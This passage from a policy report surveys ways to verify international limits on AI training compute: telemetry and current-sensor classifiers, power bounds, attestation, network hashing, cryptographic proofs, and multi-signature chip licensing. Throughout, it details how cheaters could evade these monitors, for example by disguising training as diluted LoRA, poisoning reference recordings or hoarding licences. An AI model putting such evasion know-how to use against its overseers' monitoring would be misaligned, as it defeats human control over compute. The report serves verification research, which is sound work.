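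Small numerical differences appear even if the provider is honest. The verifier therefore measures the discrepancy to judge whether ordinary noise could have caused it, or whether the provider must have used another model, a lower-precision number format or different settings. Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with devices that record network traffic.

Re-running declared work gives strong evidence that it is genuine, provided both sides trust the machines used for the re-run, but it gives no evidence about work the owner didn't declare. An owner could perform every declared job honestly and still train a secret model when the chips would otherwise be idle.

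### Recognising training from the outside

Measuring how a chip behaves is one way to find hidden work. Training and inference load a chip differently because training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as computing an answer. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. But in those tests, nobody was trying to hide anything.

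Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether chip readings can reveal training that someone is trying to hide. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw, once a second over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five further rounds, they invented disguises and improved the classifier, testing it each time on a type of disguise it had not seen. The classifier still caught most of them, but its detection rate fell to 43% on the hardest.

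That disguise was "diluted LoRA", in which the cheater mixes LoRA updates with a lot of ordinary inference. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. It is better suited to modifying an existing model than to building a new one, so the 43% overstates the threat to a limit on large training runs.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips running only inference would produce about 3,000 false flags. A verifier could use such a tool to decide where to look more closely, but not as grounds for an accusation.

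A more basic weakness is that the owner controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay readings recorded during innocent work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of an H200. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updates the weights, because it is then mostly waiting for its memory.

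Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, with detection rates between 48% and 88% depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised those rates to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. With the same slowdowns, the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would take between 40 and 94 days, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

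Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor from recordings of an H200's current during permitted work only, and it raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. To hide training, an owner has to imitate the permitted work closely, which is harder than not looking like training. In a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

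One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 alarms an hour. The parties would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them. That should be possible, because a large training run would affect thousands of chips at once.

Recordings of permitted work can also be sabotaged. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of them to set the alarm's threshold. Slipping 90 seconds of training into them was enough to make the monitor miss a training run that shared the chip with inference. The monitor still seemed to work, because it raised no alarms on permitted work and recognised undisguised training when tested. A verifier would therefore have to watch the chips very closely while making the recordings.

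These experiments with current sensors used one chip at a time, and Kimpson's used a very small model of 168 million weights. Nobody was adjusting a disguise in response to the monitor. The results are encouraging, but the experiments fell far short of a test on a working data centre.

### Measuring how much work the chips did

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter gives only a very loose measure of computation. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the voltage and where in memory the data are, all of which the owner controls.

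A cheater can exploit this by doing the declared work as efficiently as possible and spending the energy saved on hidden work. The most it can hide within the energy budget is

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + slack] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and the slack is the uncertainty in how much energy goes to uses other than computing, such as cooling. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

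Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, showed that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the one used to declare capacity. This limit is deliberately cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% with further restrictions on the owner, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions to measure its energy use.

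The example cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak rate of 10^20 operations a second. If the A100 figures applied to it, an owner who hid 41% of its capacity could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 28 days, about as quickly as doing it openly. With 5.9% hidden, the run would take six and a half months. A power meter is therefore a poor way to count operations by itself, but it is a useful addition to re-running because it limits how much work the owner could have left undeclared.

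### Asking the chip what it is running

Confidential computing is a set of security features that encrypt a chip's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Combined with attestation, it also lets outsiders check the software. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key, so a verifier who recognises the hash knows which program is running. If that program keeps an accurate log of the chip's work, the verifier gets a detailed record with almost no slowdown.

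Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common, and think this approach could eventually leave less room for error than any other. But companies usually use confidential computing to protect a customer's data from the cloud provider. Under a treaty, it would have to withstand attacks by a state with years of physical access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that monitoring firmware that can attest to its own readings does not exist yet.

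The parties would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, with China relying on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance against a highly capable saboteur. For example, someone in the factory could change the chemical make-up of a few transistors, and no software update could repair the chip.

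### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way around this problem that does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. They would place a device on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier would then pick some hashes at random. The owner would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

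The owner needs to be sure that the device sends out only hashes. A glass splitter, which has no electronics, would divert part of the light in the outgoing cable to the owner's computer, which can recalculate each hash and compare it with the one sent. The verifier, in turn, worries that the owner will hide messages in the traffic. To prevent this, the device would use random numbers that both sides generate together to rewrite the parts of each data packet that senders can normally choose freely, and would even out the packets' timing.

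The rewriting doesn't have to be perfect to keep a model's weights from leaking. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that through a hidden channel at a kilobyte a second would take more than 30 years. Short messages could still get out, and someone could carry out a disk in a pocket, so the scheme also needs guards and cameras.

This arrangement makes the results of secret training hard to use, since neither the new model nor its answers could easily leave the building, but it does not directly prevent the training. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far it is only a design. They are also working on recorders that would capture what the chips send one another over a data centre's internal network during training.

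### Proof by cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a particular computation correctly, without revealing anything about the private data involved. The developer first commits to the model's weights with a kind of hash. It then converts the computation into a very large set of equations and answers random challenges about them, which a developer who had cheated would almost certainly fail. Nobody has to trust the chip or its maker, and checking the finished proof takes seconds at most.

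Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that an event happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true of small computations, but the computing power a proof requires is the obstacle for large ones.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing systems. One takes just over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the example's entire 29-day run on the same cluster would take about 80 years. Proving a random one in a thousand of its steps would still use about as much compute as the run.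 The ratio would probably be higher for full training, because it changes all the weights.

Proving inference is starting to take less computing power. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system from Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second on a single H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. Proving every output of a popular chatbot would still take a lot of computing power, but proving a random sample may soon be practical.

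A proof covers only the computation the developer chose to declare, so it leaves the same gap as re-running. But it could remove the need for a trusted cluster.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can show | What the parties must trust | Results by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-running samples | That declared training or answers are genuine | The cluster that repeats the work | Pilot under way; forged transcripts remain an unsolved problem |
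| Chip readings | Whether a chip is training | The chip's own reports | 98% accuracy; 43% detection of the hardest disguise |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training or doing undeclared work | The sensor and the reference recordings | 97% accuracy in one test, all 188 hidden bursts in another |
| Power meters | An upper limit on total work | The meter | Up to 116% of capacity could be hidden, or 6% with re-running and other restrictions |
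| Confidential computing | Which program a chip is running | The chip's designer and manufacturer | In commercial use, but not against hostile states |
| Network recording | What entered and left a site | The site's physical security | Design only |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a declared computation was correct | The mathematics and the software | Fine-tuning about 1,000 times slower |

Ansari observes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both judgements can be right, because the obstacle in most rows of the table is that few people have tried to build and break the equipment. Forged transcripts may be an exception, because solving that problem requires new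 theory as well as engineering.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, recommend combining methods. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone once fully developed:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Devices that record the data passing between chips.
3. Physical sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running.
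4. Programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff, which may reveal inconsistencies in a cover story.
6. The parties' own intelligence agencies.

The verification layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

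Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a cheater. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. That is more than the 78% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example where undetected cheating brought twice the benefit. If all three have the same weakness, the chance may be no better than 50%. For instance, a compromised trusted cluster could ruin both re-running and the analysis of network recordings. An incomplete chip registry would weaken every method that starts from a list of known chips. Whistleblowers could still expose cheating in either case because they don't depend on the cluster or the registry.

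More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three layers raises a false alarm about an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time. The parties could agree to act only when at least two layers raise an alarm, but while this would cut false accusations to 0.7%, it would also reduce detection from 87.5% to 50%. A better rule would be to inspect more closely after any single alarm and require a second kind of evidence before accusing anyone.

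### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what the United States and China could verify. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. They say the available mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing, with the involvement of public authorities and industry.

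Oversight by people, such as inspectors, auditors and embedded evaluators, could start soonest and can deal with unexpected questions, but it exposes the most information to other people. Cryptographic proofs reveal almost nothing, but they take a great deal of computation and cover only declared work. Monitoring equipment in and around the data centre is the most promising way to show that the chips did no undeclared work. Distrust between the two governments matters most for this method, because one of them has to let equipment that the other has supplied or approved into its most valuable buildings.

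A sensible plan would begin with oversight, add monitoring equipment as each side gains confidence in it, and use proofs for the few claims too sensitive for any inspector to examine. Even a modest start would help, because people who inspect sites together learn what the equipment will have to do.

### Building equipment that both sides trust

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two governments decided to try out the measuring methods together on real explosions.

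The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries took measurements at each site. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, a method that measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. After the second test, the Reagan administration said it believed the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and quoted an official who said its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. By 1990 the two countries had agreed on new verification procedures.

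An equivalent for AI could be quite cheap. Each country would set up a small cluster and run a mix of declared and secret jobs on it. Visitors from the other country would bring their own sensors and try to find the secret jobs, and a neutral referee would know which jobs were secret. Some of this work has begun within countries. Amodo reports that the start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

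The comparison has limits. A nuclear test is over in an instant, whereas monitors in a data centre would have to work for years. A buried cable is also much easier to trust than a computer attached to a rival's network, because the computer might be leaking the rival's secrets. Like the cable, the glass splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design is attractive because both sides can see that it does only one thing. For parts that need a processor, Shavit recommends open-source security designs that any party can examine, though the parties would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

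The test-ban talks also show how technical doubts can serve political ends. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and presented it as a fatal flaw of seismic verification, which measures explosions through the ground tremors they cause. AI monitoring will have error rates too, and opponents of an agreement will be able to cite them. It would help if the parties decided, before seeing any results, how much error they could accept.

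### Questions that compute records cannot answer

Perfect records could establish that a developer used less than 10^26 FLOP, or that a model scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous skills, but they would not show whether the model is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that someone still has to work out whether such limits address the danger that worried the parties.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a rule under which states would have to approve an AI system before it could run, even inside the company that made it. Approval might depend on a standard set of tests. A verifier could confirm that the developer ran those tests, that the results are genuine, and that the model in use has the same weights as the one tested. But the tests may cover the wrong dangers, and a model may behave differently once it is in use.

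The same proposal would forbid certain uses of AI, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A forbidden use may need the same model, chips and amount of power as a permitted one, so the difference is visible only in the questions users ask the model and the answers it gives. Programs on a trusted cluster could search a sample of these without showing them to the verifier. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as covert influence, which is likely to be harder for rival governments than agreeing on a number of FLOP.

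## Shared control of the hardware

Under shared control, chips work only as long as an agreed number of parties keep consenting. Transparency alone lets a rival spot a forbidden training run and complain, but the run continues until its owner stops it. Shared control also differs from a unilateral off-switch, where one party decides for everyone. A bipartisan American bill of July 2026 would create a unilateral switch. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to throttle or shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. No state would willingly give a rival that power, though a company may have to accept it from its own government.

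Researchers have published three main designs for chips that several parties could control together. All three can make the chip stop unless it receives fresh permission. Withholding permission works even when the chip's location is unknown and its owner has disconnected it from the internet, so that nobody could reliably send it an "off" signal.

### Licences that run out

The simplest design is offline licensing, which Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out in detail. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain amount of use, measured in ticks of the chip's clock. A regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not create one. The chip then works as follows:

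1. When it starts up, or has used up its last licence, it checks its memory for a new one.
2. It confirms that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If so, it permanently records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and goes back to the first step.

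The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. Its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

The main advantage of the design is that it could be deployed quickly. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features the design needs, so a firmware update could add licensing to chips already sold. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and deployment about a year.

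The weakness is that a single piece of firmware protects the whole chip. Petrie compares the task with Nvidia's 2021 limit on how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. That limit also shows how such controls can fail, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it from one of the cards.

### Licence checks spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes addressing this weakness by building thousands of small licence-checking circuits, or "security blocks", into each new chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or data routing. To get a licence, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer to be signed and returned. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance. The number is new each time, so an old licence can't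 be reused.

An attacker who disables one block gains almost nothing, because the chip still gives wrong results until most of the others are disabled too. Suppose each chip has 10,000 blocks, and an attacker with a circuit-editing machine can disable one block a minute. Disabling half the blocks on 10,000 chips would take 50 million edits, or about 95 years on one machine. The blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

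This calculation fails if all the blocks share a flaw, since one method of attack might then work on every chip. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari also thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once engineers add defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. That looks fixable, as blocks twice the size would still take up only about 1% of the chip.

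### A sealed processor that enforces rules

Both of these designs turn the whole chip on or off. To block one kind of training while other work continues, the hardware needs information about what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this, called flexHEG. Each AI chip is sealed in a case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes. If someone breaks into the case, a sensor causes the secret keys to be erased, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

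A limit of 10^26 FLOP on one model could work like this:

1. The guarantee processor counts the operations its chip contributes to each intermediate result in a training run.
2. When the chip sends the result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed receipt showing the count.
3. The next guarantee processor adds its own chip's work to the total, taking care not to count anything twice.
4. If an operation would take the model's total above 10^26, the processor blocks it.

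A simple cap on each chip could not do this, because in a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each chip does only 10^21 operations, no more than in any other busy month.

The parties would share control of the rules instead of approving each job. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic arrangement in which new rules take effect only when all the approving states have signed them. The rules expire after, say, three months, so nobody can keep using an old version. States could also make "binding commitments", in which each owner locks its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period and proves to the others that it has done so. Outsiders get no power over the chips, but the owner can't back out early. If everyone promises to renew a month before expiry, a missed renewal gives the others a month's warning.

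Guarantee processors cannot enforce some rules. For example, a model that searches software for flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also note that a developer could train several models under the limit and combine them into a larger system, though they expect this to be weaker than a single large model.

### Who can stop the chips

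Any of these designs can require several signatures. If there are n parties and a licence needs k signatures, any k parties can keep the chips running, and it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop them:

| Rule | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the United States and China are the only signatories. If a licence needs only one signature, each country will sign for its own chips, and the licence will constrain neither. If it needs both, either country can halt the other's chips by refusing to sign.

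If a third party joins, perhaps a bloc of other states, and any two signatures are enough, no single government can stop the chips any more, but two parties can outvote the other. They can license a training run that it considers dangerous. Because each licence is for a particular chip, they can also keep signing for their own chips while refusing to sign for the outvoted party's. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason, though a state might accept majority rule if it can't predict which side of future votes it will be on.

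The number of signatures affects security too. Suppose that in any year each party's signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed. If the chips require both of two signatures, the chance that thieves get enough keys is only 0.01%, but the chance that a destroyed key stops every chip is 2%. If they require any two of three, both chances are about 0.03%. Backup copies of the keys make a permanent shutdown less likely, but give thieves more copies to steal.

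### How long a licence should last

A refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. The sample licence in Petrie's 2024 paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last about 5.8 days at two billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's clock speed. The next table shows how much of a 10^26 FLOP training run a site could complete after receiving its last licence, if its chips run at 40% of their peak rate. The larger site in the table is probably about as powerful as the largest site in 2026.

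| Licence length | 100,000 H100s | Site 16 times as powerful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.1% of a run | 2% of a run |
| 1 day | 3% of a run | 55% of a run |
| 1 week | 24% of a run | Nearly 4 runs |
| 30 days | 1 run | 17 runs |
| 90 days | 3 runs | 50 runs |

A one-week licence is short enough for the smaller cluster. If the rival discovers the run on day 10 and refuses all further licences, the chips stop by day 17, with 12 days of training left. At the larger site, even a one-day licence could allow more than half of a run to be completed.

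With very short licences, a broken network link would soon stop honest owners' chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore the link or deliver new licences by satellite or on a disk. The parties could reserve hourly licences for the few largest sites, whose owners can afford backup links.

With offline licensing, an owner could also save up licences before starting to cheat. Four spare weekly licences would keep the chips working for up to five weeks after a refusal, longer than the whole 29-day run. Petrie proposes issuing a new licence only after attestation confirms that the chip has used the last one.

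### When a party refuses to sign

Suppose American and Chinese chips need weekly licences signed by both governments, and the two countries clash over a naval blockade. China stops signing for American chips. If renewals are spread evenly over the week, about a seventh of those chips stop working each day. The United States would presumably refuse to sign for Chinese chips in return, and within about a week banks, hospitals and perhaps armies in both countries would lose their AI systems.

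Each side has a reason not to start, because it would lose so much. But the losses would not be equal. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so the Chinese government might decide that it would gain an advantage. Aarne and Petrie consider an even worse case, in which one state has secretly learned to unlock its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, shut down its rival's chips and keep using its own.

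One safeguard is to let some of the parties extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones. If an extension needs only one signature, no party can make demands of the others by refusing to sign. But a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for chips it claims to have lost. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, two parties can still refuse together and make demands of the third.

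A better safeguard is a fallback mode. When its licence lapses, a chip could still work in a small cluster or run models that the parties have already approved as safe. Hospitals would keep their AI while large training runs stopped, so refusing to renew a licence would be much less useful as a weapon. Ansari describes a cruder version, from RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 29-day run would then take about eight years. But detailed fallback rules have to work without updates, so the parties could not reliably fix a loophole found later.

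Aarne and Petrie also suggest applying the veto only to chips used for research and development, and always letting chips that serve customers run under the fallback rules. A dispute during a crisis would then be about future models, which is easier to tolerate than a sudden loss of services.

### Whether control makes an agreement more stable

Aarne and Petrie, who helped to develop the flexHEG proposal, conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by hardware, even though nobody could simply walk out of a hardware-enforced agreement.

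In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each of two states, winning a race is worth w, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a probability d of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. If it doesn't, the state that cheated first wins with probability q. Cheating does not pay as long as

w × (1 − d) × q < 1

If w, the value of winning, is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable when q is below 74%. If w rises to 2, q has to be below 56%.

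Enforcing the rules through hardware can raise q. When the parties only monitor each other, a state that detects cheating can immediately use its own chips to race, so the cheater's lead is small and q stays near 50%. When the hardware enforces the rules, a cheater that gets around them can race while the victim's chips are still locked. The victim may need months to unlock or replace them, which gives the cheater a longer lead.

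Enforcement would be safer if a very short breach could be decisive, because detection would come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours. Training has become much faster since then, but a 10^26 FLOP training run probably still takes about two days even at the largest site, and a newly trained model is not enough to win a conflict.

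In the model, losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which makes racing look less attractive than it probably is. The point about locked chips does not depend on that assumption, and it suggests a use for a neutral third signatory. If any two of the three signatures were enough, the victim and the neutral party could release the victim's chips without the cheater's consent.

### How close the hardware is

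When Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, there was no prototype of multi-signature control for AI training. The ratings have four levels:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
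| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Compute meters on chips, flexHEGs, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear path to a product | Multi-signature control |

The mechanisms Ansari considers most suitable for a treaty are in the bottom two rows, apart from inspection and some supply-chain controls. Multi-signature control is the only one of the 20 mechanisms rated speculative in every form.

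That rating is a little harsh on the cryptography, since cryptocurrency owners have used accounts that need several signatures for more than a decade. The missing parts are a chip controlled by such signatures and an institution to manage them. Ansari lists several unsettled questions, including who should sign and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

Ansari uses an estimate that building such mechanisms and deploying them widely would take five and a half to eight years in all. Nobody has ordered chipmakers to start, but if they started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which would allow a few states to insist on the mechanisms, could last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036, so there is almost no slack.

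Most recent equipment is for monitoring. Amodo's pilot re-runs a model's answers, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's location software will come with on-site inspections. None of these gives a second party any control over whether a chip runs. *WADJET* (2026) covers authorising jobs in hardware, but on FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) rather than the large processors used for frontier training.

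*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on offline licensing at the same time. This is sensible because regulators could use the same licence files and approval process for a firmware version now and a hardware version later.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how a state might react to a chip that a foreigner could switch off. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In July the US government said it would allow sales again after blocking them for three months. On 31 July, in the summons described earlier, China's internet regulator told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips but gave no technical evidence.

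Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 anyway.

Beijing may have had other motives, such as helping Huawei sell more chips. Still, suspicion alone was enough to cause the dispute, and Nvidia had no good way to disprove it because its designs are secret and a customer cannot rule out a hidden circuit just by using the chip.

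Shared control would answer part of China's complaint by giving China its own key. But if Nvidia alone could sign the chip's firmware, anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing key, or could compel the company to use it, could install a version that ignored China's signature. Firmware updates, like licences, would therefore need both signatures, and China would have to be able to examine the hardware.

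Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to build hardware for rivals that distrust each other. The two sides could design it together and justify every choice, which would make a deliberate flaw harder to hide. Alternatively, each case could contain two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock down if their outputs differed. Each side could also build the sealed cases for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not let one side build the other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let the builder restrict its rival's chips, as China feared with the H20.

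The parties would also have to check what the factory produced. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, and comparing detailed images of their chips with the agreed design. If someone had altered 2,800 devices, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

Reber's warning about hackers applies even to a switch that both governments trust. The main version of Petrie's embedded design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker would have to target the signing keys or the network that delivers licences. Multiple signatures, backups and a fallback mode would limit the damage, but a chip without an off-switch would not have this risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the parties think an unstoppable training run would be.

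### Tampering and chips without the mechanism

An owner has years of physical access to its chips and may be willing to destroy some of them to learn how to unlock the rest. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies would mostly look for flaws in the software. Well-funded private groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its emissions. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but they could hardly do that to thousands of chips one at a time. Sabotage in the design office or factory is more promising for a state because it can affect a whole production run. Ansari concludes that hardware that can be broken is still adequate if breaking it costs companies and private groups more than complying, and if inspectors can tell when a state has tampered with it.

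The 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count are a bigger obstacle, since manufacturers did not build them for shared control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofits and firmware changes as well as new chips. A modified network card, protected by locks, seals and cameras, could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. This would be much easier to defeat than a sealed case, but it could start sooner. Owners would also have to cooperate, and Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Neither condition would persuade an owner who planned to cheat with the chips it already had.

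Chinese-made chips need a separate solution, because neither Nvidia nor the US government can update a Huawei Ascend. China would have to add the mechanism itself and let others inspect its factories. It could later leave the agreement by making chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie accept that any state with its own chip industry could do this, but such an exit would be gradual and give the others time to respond.

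### Depending on a rival

Many states would object to shared control even if the hardware worked perfectly. They already complain about depending on American decisions. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that US licensing rules draw even small chip buyers into "a comprehensive U.S. regulatory network". Ansari thinks many states would reject any system that let one country disable chips remotely, however well it was engineered.

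The United States would also object, because a two-signature rule would let Beijing stop American data centres. Washington would be giving up more than Beijing, because it has more chips. Neither government is likely to put its whole AI industry under such a rule in the near future.

The two countries could start with far fewer chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a prototype quantity of internationally trusted hardware would be useful for testing AI models, because it could keep the model secret from the testers and their questions secret from the model's owner. A few hundred chips that need both countries' signatures would not put either economy at risk, and would let both sides practice signing, refusing and recovering from a refusal before anything important depended on it.

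## Shared control of an AI project

Instead of holding a veto over each other's chips, rivals could build advanced AI together. In a joint AI project, several states or companies own the compute and decide together what to train and what to release. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. People use the name for several different arrangements, and a project can have any one of these without the rest:

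- Pooled money: American allies help pay for the F-35 fighter, but the United States runs the programme.
- Pooled compute: partners use the same machines and each chooses its own experiments. In its simplest form, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, a CERN for AI would just supply computing to large research projects.
- Shared decisions: chips that need two states' signatures provide this even if each state pays for and owns its own cluster.
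- Shared benefits: outsiders could get cheap access to a model, or part of the profits, without paying or voting.

Only shared decisions amount to shared control, because a partner that merely pays or benefits cannot stop a training run.

Governments have not yet proposed sharing decisions about training. *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to widen researchers' access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding science. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization was also about coordination between states. All the detailed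 designs for joint projects come from researchers.

### What partners can see from inside

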